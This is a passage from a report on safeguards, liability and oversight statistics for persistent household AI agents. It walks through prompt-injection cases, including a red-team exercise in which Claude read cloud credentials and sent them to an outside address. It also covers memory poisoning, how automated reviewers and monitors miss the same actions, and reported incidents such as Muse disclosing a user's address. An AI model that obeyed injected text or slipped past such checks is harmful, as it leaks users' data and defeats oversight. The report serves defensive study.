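2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. It uploaded them to Anthropic using the attacker's key.
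4. The proxy saw Anthropic's address, which Cowork needs in order to work, and let the upload through.

Anthropic now passes such requests only if they carry the session's own token. The gap would be wider for a household agent, because permission to use Gmail lets it email anyone. The developer has to limit what the agent may do at each service as well as which services it may reach.

Traffic limits matter most when the user has been fooled too. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it. The prompt looked like routine setup, but one step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the agent's own user, nothing about it looked like an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on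 traffic and file access work in this situation. People at home copy prompts from friends and social media, and they are probably no harder to fool than an employee of an AI company.

### Limiting what the agent can do

With **an approval request that bypasses the model**, the software halts the tool call, shows the user what it contains and runs it only if the user presses a button. This avoids relying on the agent to ask for permission in the chat, where it may fail to ask, describe the action badly or mistake a stranger's text for the user's approval.

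xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes an approval request as a card that shows the proposed operation and its inputs, sometimes with a warning such as "This can't be undone". Text from an email or a web page doesn't count as the user's request. For logins saved in the password manager 1Password, Dots go further by having the user check the website's address and approve the login in 1Password itself.

If Grok Bot started the work without the user, an approval request expires after about ten minutes and the action doesn't run, according to xAI. Treating silence as a refusal is a secure default for a persistent agent. However, the expired request may include an option to always allow the action in future, which is tempting for a user who has just found a night's work unfinished.

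The developer also has to make sure the agent asks for permission before it acts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's project could run a command before the user answered.

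**A spending cap** limits how much money the agent can waste while nobody is checking. If the payment software refuses anything above $50 a day and the user checks the account once a week, the agent can waste at most $350 before the user notices. An instruction to the model doesn't guarantee that limit. The right amount differs between households, but the same enforcement works for all of them.

**Banned actions** are those the agent may never take, even with permission. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI's rule for dots that the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money", require the user to take over. Doing these tasks themselves takes most people a few minutes a month. A ban's firmness depends on what enforces it. An agent with no connection to a bank can't make a transfer, but one that controls a browser could in principle click any button on the bank's site, so the software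 has to recognise a transfer page to enforce the ban.

**Delay and undo** let the user cancel or reverse the agent's mistakes. The software can put files in a bin instead of deleting them, save a copy before each change, or hold a message before sending it. Undo takes less of the user's attention than approval, because the user needs it only when something has gone wrong.

A delay has to match how often the user checks. If someone checks once a day and the software holds each email for an hour, they have about a 4% chance (1 in 24) of seeing a given email before it goes. A 12-hour hold raises that to 50%, and a 24-hour hold guarantees them a chance to see it, though they may still overlook it. Few people would accept a day's delay on every email, but it would be easier to accept for a first payment to a new recipient, where a day rarely matters and the money may be hard to recover.

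### Updates and the stop control

**Automatic updates** pass all three parts of the test. Finding flaws takes expertise, keeping up with them takes constant attention, and everyone needs the same fix. Companies that host agents can update them without involving the user, but OpenClaw's automatic updater is off unless the user finds it and turns it on.

Updates can also introduce new dangers. Anthropic points out that a tool running on somebody else's server can change its behaviour at any time after the user approves it. The company continually reviews the tools in its own directory and advises people to test any others on fake data first. That advice is reasonable for a programmer, but a household user is unlikely to have a fake mailbox, so the developer has to do the testing.

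**A stop control outside the agent** has to work through the software that runs the agent's loop, because a stop message may reach the model too late or not at all. It should block every further tool call, cancel the agent's schedules and revoke its access to accounts. Cowork makes the last step easier by giving each session its own limited token, which the software can cancel without affecting the user's login.

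According to Xcelcor, the user pauses a dot from a menu in its profile, signs it out of websites by clearing cookies in the cloud browser settings, and disconnects 1Password in the password settings. A frightened user would be better off with one button that does all three.

The table compares the safeguards by the four sources of danger: overreach, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

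| Safeguard | What it covers | User's attention | Usefulness it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | All four, but only for files and programs outside the machine | None | The agent can't use the rest of the user's computer |
| Hidden credentials | Theft of passwords through injection or by a misaligned model | One approval per login | Some websites may not work |
| Read-only access | Unwanted changes from all four, but not leaks | One choice at setup | The agent can't send, book or tidy |
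| Control of outgoing traffic | Leaks from all four, except through permitted services | None | Unlisted websites don't work |
| Approval that bypasses the model | Overreach and mistakes the user can recognise, and some injections | Every time | Work waits for an answer |
| Spending cap | Loss of money from all four, above the cap | One choice at setup | The user makes large purchases |
| Banned actions | All four, for those actions | None | The user does them by hand |
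| Delay and undo | All four, if the user looks in time | Some, before the time runs out | Urgent messages go out late |
| Automatic updates | Known flaws that attackers could use | None | An update may break something |
| Stop control outside the agent | Further harm from all four | The user has to notice first | Almost none |

Seven of the ten work while the user is asleep. The exceptions are approval, delay and the stop control.

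### How Muse and dots are built

According to Meta, each user has a virtual machine that holds Muse and the user's data and credentials. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. The Sentinel can also consult the user.

The Sentinel's position provides containment because Muse can't bypass it, but the Sentinel is an automated reviewer and can make mistakes. If Meta's description is accurate, the Sentinel must have approved the message in which Muse gave Matt Robb's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. Robb had chosen "always allow", and a reviewer that follows such a setting has little basis for blocking a message like this.

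OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Users can also decide how freely a dot may open websites. One setting makes the dot ask before opening each new site. Another is "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against using.

Both designs use a separate machine, hidden passwords, a second check, and approval before a purchase. They differ more on memory. Meta tells users that they can have Muse forget specific things. According to Xcelcor, people can't currently view, delete or edit a dot's individual memories, and switching off ChatGPT's memory doesn't erase what the dot already has. This matters for security as well as privacy because, as Anthropic warns, an injected instruction that gets into an agent's memory comes back every time the agent starts. Few users would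 recognise a planted memory, so the developer has to screen memories in any case, but users who can't see the memories can't delete even one that looks odd.

Employee reports raise doubts about how well Muse's separation works. In November, two months after the launch, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) described internal posts at Meta that Reuters had reviewed. Employees wrote that Muse had read encrypted messages, invented purchases and sent them chats that seemed meant for other people. Some feared that it was mixing up accounts.

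Сизов (2026) reports in *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* that a weather update Muse gave one employee also included balances of $2,722.58 at one bank and $5,899.57 at another. Another employee was using Muse on her personal phone when it reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, as Ma (2026) also reports in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*. She was sure she had never given it access to other apps. Encryption protects a message on its way between phones, but software with access to the screen or notifications can read it like any other text.

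Muse may have made up the bank balances, as language models often do, in which case nobody's data leaked. If the balances belonged to somebody else, the isolation between users had failed, and no setting on either person's phone could have prevented it. The posts don't show which happened. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called the cases isolated incidents. Meta also told TechCrunch that employees test different versions of Muse from the public's. That is a fair reason not to assume that customers had the same problems, but they may have.

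OpenAI also runs persistent agents for its own staff. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes five safeguards. Trusted control services manage the agents from outside, a sandbox limits what their code can touch, and the automated reviewer checks requests to go beyond the sandbox. Each agent has its own identity, and staff can observe what it does. A household agent can have all of these except staff to observe it. It also usually works under its user's name, so someone who receives an email may not be able to tell whether the user or the agent wrote it.

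### Two powers out of three

Developers keep adding defences against prompt injection because none of them is complete. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. A filter that looks for strange commands will have trouble catching a polite email that sounds like a colleague.

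The alternative is to assume that an attack will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. In October 2025 Meta published a guideline for this, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three powers:

- It processes content that strangers could have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

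An agent that needs all three powers shouldn't work unsupervised. Meta's rule requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Frontier Model Forum describes a similar combination, the "lethal trifecta", whose third power covers only external communication.

A household agent could follow the rule by splitting its day into sessions. It prepares the morning report in a session where it can read the user's email, including email from strangers, but can't send anything, so it can't carry out a hidden instruction. It books restaurants in a session where it can browse the web and fill in forms but can't access the user's files. It sends invoices in a session where it works from the user's own records and opens no incoming mail, so it can't pick up a hidden instruction. The separation fails if notes pass freely between sessions, because they can carry a planted instruction.

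Muse has all three powers when it bargains with strangers on behalf of someone whose address it knows, so Meta's own rule requires supervision. This safeguard is weak for a lone user because it relies on a person's approval for the most dangerous combination of powers, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command. The rule also does little to prevent overreach and honest mistakes, since an agent with only two of the powers can still delete the wrong folder.

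The brief also suggests narrowing each power instead of removing one. The agent might handle mail only from known senders, or send only to approved recipients. A research design called CaMeL enforces similar limits in software. It turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything from outside, then tracks where each piece of data came from as the program runs. If the user asks the agent to send their accountant a summary of this week's mail, text in an email can affect the summary but can't change who receives it. The design works poorly for requests such as "do whatever my manager's emails ask", because the instructions are supposed to come from the email.

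### If users switch the protections off

Most Claude Code users have at some point turned off some of its approval prompts, so protections that users can disable may not last. But people mainly disable protections that interrupt them, and containment reduces interruptions. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox, approval prompts fell by 84%. With the same reduction, a household agent would ask for approval 48 times a day instead of 300, and a user who spent 8 seconds on each request could answer them all in under seven minutes. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because sending messages and making payments always require access outside the sandbox.

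Developers can also leave out the switch or make it expire after one task, but they often add a warning instead. OpenAI's *Elevated risk labels* tells users to turn on certain features only if they understand and are comfortable with the extra risks, and says the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address those risks. This leaves users to make a judgement that requires expertise.

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced in February 2026, is stricter but optional. It can limit or disable features such as web browsing to keep data from leaking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says the company began with workplaces and planned to offer it to consumers later. It should help people who know they are likely targets, such as journalists. Most others will leave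 it off, as they did with two-step verification when it was optional.

### Agents that no company operates

OpenClaw has developers, but no single company runs every copy. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents of this kind insecure by default, because a single loop combines untrusted content, independent action, add-ons and broad access to the computer. The paper treats this as a software engineering problem, which makes it the developers' responsibility.

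The project can do much of that work without the operator. It can ship safe defaults and could use the same isolation software as Cowork. It can also screen add-ons centrally. OpenClaw reported closing more than 700 moderation issues on its skills marketplace in one month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose work the automatic scan had wrongly flagged, so honest authors also lose time to screening. The security firm Trail of Bits has audited the code, and Tencent's security team helps to scan every upload, according to OpenClaw.

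Safeguards that need constant attention are harder to provide. The project can publish a fix but can't install it on a machine whose owner has switched updates off, and it can't see that somebody's agent is deleting their mail. A company can provide that attention by hosting the agent, and Microsoft has built its Autopilot agent on OpenClaw. A hosted agent is usually safer for a non-expert. People who host the software themselves to keep their data away from large companies give up some protection.

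### What central monitoring costs in privacy

A company that runs millions of agents can notice patterns that no single user can, such as the same strange email reaching ten thousand agents in an hour. Willison, who considers 99% protection a failing grade in application security, liked OpenAI's plan to watch for new attacks across its whole user base. This monitoring wouldn't protect the first victims, but it should let the company stop a successful attack soon afterwards.

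Some safeguards require the developer to examine what people's agents are doing. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that agent companies and the data they collect will become targets. A personal agent's records may include medical letters, bank statements and private messages in one place.

Some monitoring requires little access to content. A program doesn't have to read any emails to raise an alarm when an agent deletes 200 of them in three minutes. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that reads the content but keeps it from OpenAI's staff. Automated checks look for patterns across many interactions, including an agent that continues after being told to stop, and OpenAI receives only the type of problem and its severity. The system is for business customers who build on OpenAI's models,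 and OpenAI was still testing it with early customers in August.

Meta has announced a version of Muse's machine that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read the contents or inspect the agent's work from outside. The Sentinel could still check each action, because it runs inside the machine, and could report only the number of attacks it blocked. Users would keep most of their protection, but Meta would find it harder to recognise a new attack and warn other users.

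### Is a tightly limited agent still worth having?

OpenAI advertises dots as "built to handle everything" in *Introducing dots*, but its general advice on prompt injection is to avoid broad instructions, such as asking an agent to review your email and take whatever action is needed. Someone who followed that advice would have much less use for a persistent agent. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the same conflict. Granting each permission for one task and withdrawing it afterwards is safer, but a main attraction of these agents is recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

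The objection is strong against read-only access and the strictest reading of the Rule of Two, but weak against hidden passwords, automatic updates or a working stop button, which hardly reduce what the agent can do. Some limits make an agent more useful because they let it work alone. Anthropic offers programmers a sealed environment so that Claude Code can run without anyone approving each action. A household agent with a card limited to $50, a recycle bin it can't empty and a one-day hold on payments to new recipients could do a lot overnight with little at risk.

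These limits make the agent somewhat less convenient. It can negotiate the price of a keyboard at midnight, but it has to wait for its owner's approval before it accepts the offer and gives a stranger the address.

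## Who answers for harm the user could not have prevented?

When a developer leaves out a safeguard, or the safeguard fails, the companies' terms mostly assign the loss to the user. The law overrides those terms in some cases, but it does little about a wrong purchase or a disclosed address, which are among the harms early users have reported.

### What the terms ask of users

The section on dots in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, makes users responsible for transactions and for "actions [dots] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. They must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

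The word "appropriate" doesn't limit how much oversight the user must do, so after a loss, a company can always argue that oversight which missed the harmful action wasn't appropriate.

Anthropic's terms for Claude make a narrower demand, according to ConductAtlas' *User Solely Responsible For App Actions* (2026), which is that before connecting Claude to another service, "you should ensure you have the authority to grant such access". Even this can be hard at home, where a calendar or mailbox may contain information about the whole family. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, found similar clauses on 282 of 352 platforms, but its category is broad enough to include a request to keep a password secret.

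Meta's terms for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it acquired, make people solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

These companies know that users are poor reviewers. Axios reported that Meta executives acknowledged the risk of approval fatigue at Muse's launch. Yet Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that each person "stays in control". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, Altman warned users of that earlier agent that attackers might trick it "in ways we can't predict", and advised giving it as little access as possible. That is good advice, but users can hardly weigh a risk that the developer can't predict.

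### What European law leaves for a household agent

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act reads like a description of what a household overseer needs. The developer must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and stop it. Article 26 adds that an organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

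Both articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that reads email and orders groceries is not usually high-risk, so Article 14 does not normally apply to it, even if a company uses it to order coffee for the office. The Act also excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer, so a home user has no legal duty under the Act to oversee the agent well. This exclusion does not reduce developers' duties.

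Some lighter duties remain. For example, developers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This helps a stranger negotiating with the agent more than it helps the agent's owner.

The new Product Liability Directive is potentially stronger. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. A contract can't exclude this liability. An agent already on sale can come under the new rules if a later update changes it substantially.

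Under the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Both points fit agents closely. A developer that knows its users approve by reflex would therefore struggle to argue that such an approval was unforeseeable, although a court may still reduce compensation if the user was partly at fault.

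The main limit is the kind of damage covered: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A private person whose agent wiped years of family photographs might be able to claim the cost of restoring them. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive that would have made claims of fault against AI companies easier to prove, so other claims depend mostly on national law.

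From December 11, 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to ship them in a secure default configuration. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out. OpenClaw's automatic updates are off by default. However, the Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and gives lighter duties to foundations that support such software, so it may not cover OpenClaw's own releases. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would find it harder to avoid the Act.

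### When the agent pays in the United States

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of why payment law has trouble with agents. A user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family trip. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so the user lacks the usual grounds for a dispute.

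Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, protects customers against unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. Under the official commentary, if a customer gives a relative or co-worker access to an account and that person spends more than the customer allowed, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person's authority has ended.

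The rule refers to persons, and an agent isn't one. A bank could treat the agent as the customer's own tool, or treat the company behind it as the person who received access. Either way, a mistaken purchase by an agent with permission to pay was probably authorised. The customer has a better argument after a prompt injection, because a thief caused the payment. But the thief used access that the customer had given to the agent, and the rule is unclear on whether that makes the payment authorised.

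Customers can also be liable for later unauthorised transfers if they don't report one within 60 days of the bank statement that shows it. Vogel (2026) reports in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* that the median incident in a public record of 59 agent incidents took 70 days to come to light. Not all of those incidents involved payments, and a wrong payment is easier to find than a leak, but the comparison is still a good reason to read the statement.

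ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature for dots, falls outside Regulation E for now. It accepts credit cards but not debit cards, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), and credit cards have their own federal rules. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase and keeps the existing card protections for "eligible disputes". Since the user approves each purchase, a wrong one is plainly authorised. The feature expanded to Plus subscribers with American Express cards in early December, according to Apetrei (2026) in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*. OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases over time, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, and it will then be harder to tell whether a wrong purchase was authorised.

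The purchase is probably binding too. FPF's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract without anyone reviewing it. According to FPF, people can undo a transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and a company's terms can't remove that right. But the Act's wording covers only errors that an individual makes in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as a shop's website. If the user's own agent makes the error, this exception could apply only if a court treated the error as the user's. Most online shops also show the order before payment, which gives the agent a chance to correct it even if its user never sees the page.

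### Blaming the agent, and the federal inquiry

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" means that the law applies to users as well, although Vogel describes it as a limit on companies. If an agent defames a neighbour, neither its owner nor its developer can blame its autonomy. Both can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the fault with somebody else, so the law doesn't determine how they divide the loss.

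The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, a much wider subject than household agents. Axios reported later in October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry has not produced a finding against either company.

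The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Experiments on approval prompts are evidence about whether users can reasonably avoid the harm. If most people approve a plainly dangerous command, a company can't easily argue that a prompt made the harm avoidable. The FTC can also act against deceptive claims, which might include a promise of control that the product doesn't deliver.

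### British rules on terms and passwords

Since April 29, 2024, the UK has banned manufacturers from shipping consumer connected products with a universal default password. Each device must have its own password or one that the user sets. The ban covers devices such as cameras and routers, not agents sold as software, but it is a useful precedent because Parliament made manufacturers responsible for a bad setting instead of expecting millions of owners to change it.

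The UK relies on general consumer law for agents, and under that law an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. When Meta launched Muse there on November 24, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) stated that personal agents are subject to the same rules as any other product. Companies must not mislead customers or leave out key information, and their terms must be fair. Meta had changed its terms after talks with the CMA, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The CMA didn't formally approve the product or identify the changed clauses, so users can't tell whether the changes affect who pays for an agent's mistakes.

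*UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told Meta before the launch that users must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data. Meta voluntarily committed to keeping the regulator informed.

### One blind and one address

Suppose Ana lets her agent spend up to $200 without asking on each purchase, and has set messages to "always allow". She asks for a blind for the kitchen window. The agent orders a $180 made-to-measure blind in the width of the bedroom window, and the seller won't take it back. To arrange delivery, the agent gives the seller her address and the days when nobody will be home. The table shows roughly how each set of rules would treat her if she lived where it applies.

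| Rules | The wrong blind | The address and dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms | Ana is responsible | Ana is responsible |
| US contract law | Probably binding | Not relevant |
| US payment law | Probably authorised | Not relevant |
| California's AB 316 | The company can't blame the agent's autonomy, but Ana must prove the rest of her case | The same |
| EU product liability | No claim for a purely financial loss | No claim unless it leads to injury or property damage |
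| EU and UK consumer law | An unfair term wouldn't bind her, though she would still need grounds for a refund | The same |
| EU and UK data protection law | Not relevant | Possible compensation if the company broke the rules |

Her standing permissions weaken her position in almost every row. Standing permissions were also central to Matt Robb's case. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had.

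Even a good claim is worth little if it costs more than $180 to pursue, so a refund that needs no lawyer could help Ana more than any of these laws. Stripe's payment service for Muse offers guaranteed no-fee returns, SiliconANGLE reports. But a return wouldn't cover every loss. Vogel says the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. The agent booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee.

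### Who should bear the loss?

Wagman proposes deciding in advance which party could prevent the harm most cheaply. That party is often the developer. Suppose ten million people each have a one in 1,000 chance a year of losing $300 to the same design flaw. Together they lose about $3 million a year, so a $1 million fix is well worth making. But each user's expected loss is only 30 cents a year, too little to justify even ten minutes of checking. If users bear the loss, the developer's only reason to fix the flaw is to protect its reputation.

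Card companies used liability to solve a similar problem. When they introduced chip cards, they shifted liability for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud to whichever party had not adopted the chip, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. Wagman adds that insurers can price a risk once it is clear who carries it.

The first argument for leaving losses with users is that only they know why they are unhappy with a purchase. Ana may have measured the wrong window herself, or she may dislike the blind. A developer that refunded every purchase a user called a mistake would also be paying for changes of mind. Users with a guaranteed refund would have less reason to write a clear request or keep a permission narrow, and careful users would pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones. Developers might refuse risky tasks, even for people who understand the risk and want the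 help. A volunteer who publishes a free agent could not afford to pay refunds.

Users already bear most of these losses under current terms, and many still grant broad permissions and skip the prompts. This weakens the argument about carelessness, which assumes that people would be careful if they had to pay. Liability can improve deliberate choices, such as whether to connect a savings account, but it can't make someone notice a dangerous action among hundreds of harmless ones.

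Developer liability could also backfire if the law treated every click as the user's informed consent. FPF notes that companies already use confirmation prompts partly to reduce the risk of customers being able to undo a transaction. If developers escaped liability whenever the user pressed "approve", they would have a reason to ask about everything, which would add to approval fatigue.

The chip rule relied on a fact that anyone could check. It is harder to check whether an agent misunderstood its user, but some failures leave a clear record, such as exceeding a spending cap or paying a new recipient without asking. Developers could bear the losses from these failures without anyone having to judge what the user meant. Vague requests would still lead to disputes, and the user would need access to the log to argue their case. Under a rule that agents must ask before ordering anything nonreturnable,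 the developer would be liable for Ana's $180 if the agent hadn't asked. If she had approved a screen that showed the width and the words "no returns", the loss would more reasonably be hers.

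## How much assurance do all the checks add up to?

How often users need a refund depends on how many harmful actions get past the checks. Nobody has measured this for household agents, so this example uses an invented rate of harm. Suppose an agent takes 50 consequential actions a day, or 18,250 a year, and one in 2,000 would do serious harm if it ran. The agent would then attempt about nine such harmful actions a year.

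A user who catches 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's paid testers, lets about eight through. An automated reviewer that catches 89%, as auto mode did on the same planted commands, lets about one through. But if harms arrive at random, an average of one a year still means a 63% chance of at least one in any year.

The answer depends heavily on the share of the agent's actions that are harmful, which is an invented number here. The reviewer would let through one harmful action every ten years if one action in 20,000 were harmful, and ten a year if one in 200 were. A catch rate therefore provides no assurance until someone also measures how often the agent attempts something harmful.

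### Two checks can miss the same actions

Multiplying the two miss rates overstates how much the checks catch together. Auto mode's reviewer missed 11% of the planted commands and the testers missed 86.4%. Together they let 10.4% through, compared with the 9.5% expected if their misses were unrelated. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, about 5%, whereas their overall catch rate of 13.6% would have stopped about 16. In the household example, the 0.6 percentage points that the human check added would prevent one extra harmful action about every 19 years.

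The same command can fool both because both judge it largely by how it looks. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), for programs that separate teams write to do the same job. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Experiments had found that adding a second version improved reliability, but by much less than you would expect from multiplying the two failure rates.

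Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found the same pattern in checks on agents, using 560 actions that should be blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. Multiplying those rates predicts that the two together would miss 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. Pairing one judge with a fixed set of rules that looked for dangerous patterns in the text worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

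A second check therefore seems to add most when it works differently from the first. Making one check more accurate may not improve the combination at all. When Yang added more patterns to the rules, the rules missed a fifth fewer actions, but any group of three AI judges would have stopped all the newly caught ones anyway.

This is a reason to doubt that the 5% figure applies to someone at home, who has private knowledge that neither the reviewer nor Anthropic's testers had. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and an agent's real mistakes may be harder for everyone to spot. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% miss rate from its synthetic attacks as the rate in real use, and the same caution applies to the 11%.

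### What a clean month proves

Most users will judge their agent by their own experience with it. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out what a record without harm can show. If each action has a chance p of doing harm, the chance that n actions in a row do none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so after n harmless actions, a user can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful actions is below about 3/n.

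*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic injuries to blood vessels. These records were compatible with injury rates from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

At 50 actions a day, a month without a failure is 1,500 clean actions. By the rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 500, or about 36 failures a year. To rule out more than one failure a year, the user would need about 55,000 clean actions, which would take three years.

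The 36 is the worst rate the record can't rule out, and it would be a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that conservative upper bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later calculations. A more useful question is how well a clean month distinguishes good protection from bad. In the household example, a user who lets through eight harmful actions a year has a 52% chance of a clean month, and one whose reviewer lets through one a year has a 92% chance. About half of the badly protected users would see nothing wrong in their first month.

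Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, a period without failures gives an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be clean. By the same formula, a clean month gives only a 1 in 13 chance that the following year will be clean. Real users usually know something about the product beforehand, so this is probably too pessimistic, but any extra confidence has to come from evidence other than the clean month.

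Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. They work for Pheo, which makes a competing control, but their arithmetic is easy to check. At 95% confidence, ten clean approvals in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%, and it would take 59 to rule out a rate above 5%.

They also point out that a person was reviewing the agent while it built up that record. If the reviewer refused bad actions, the record is clean partly because of the reviewer, and the agent may do worse once the review stops. For the same reason, a good year with an automated reviewer switched on is weak evidence that the agent would be safe without it.

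A month may also look clean only because nobody has found the damage yet. In the record of agent incidents Vogel described, the median time to discovery was 70 days.

### Updates, new tasks and attackers

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but an agent's rate can change suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one might be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. Three years without failure would therefore count only if the agent had no important updates in that time, and no current agent is likely to go that long without one.

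Users may not know that a model has changed. Yang requested a particular AI model as one of the judges, and the vendor supplied a different version for 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field in the record of each call, where few household users would look.

The rate can also change when an agent takes on new tasks. In the same study, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of technical tasks they were not written for, compared with 13.4% overall. Summer Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox before it deleted mail from her real one. A user who has let an agent book restaurants for a year has learned very little about how it will handle a tax return.

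Attackers choose when and how to strike, so a year without attacks provides almost no evidence of resistance to them. They can also keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a perfect test record can support when an agent may attempt a dangerous task many times. In its example, the task has four steps, and the agent failed all ten test attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that it has a less than 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts. A persistent agent that saves notes between runs is probably closer to the second case.

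Developers can run far more tests than any user. A company could simulate 55,000 household actions quickly, so the number of trials needn't stop it from ruling out a failure rate of one per user per year. Littlewood and Strigini considered far stricter targets, such as one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. With no other evidence, the software would have to run for about a billion hours without failure before an engineer could give it an even chance of running another billion without failure.

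Cheaper computing has helped since then. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They now mainly doubted whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the program that judged the results.

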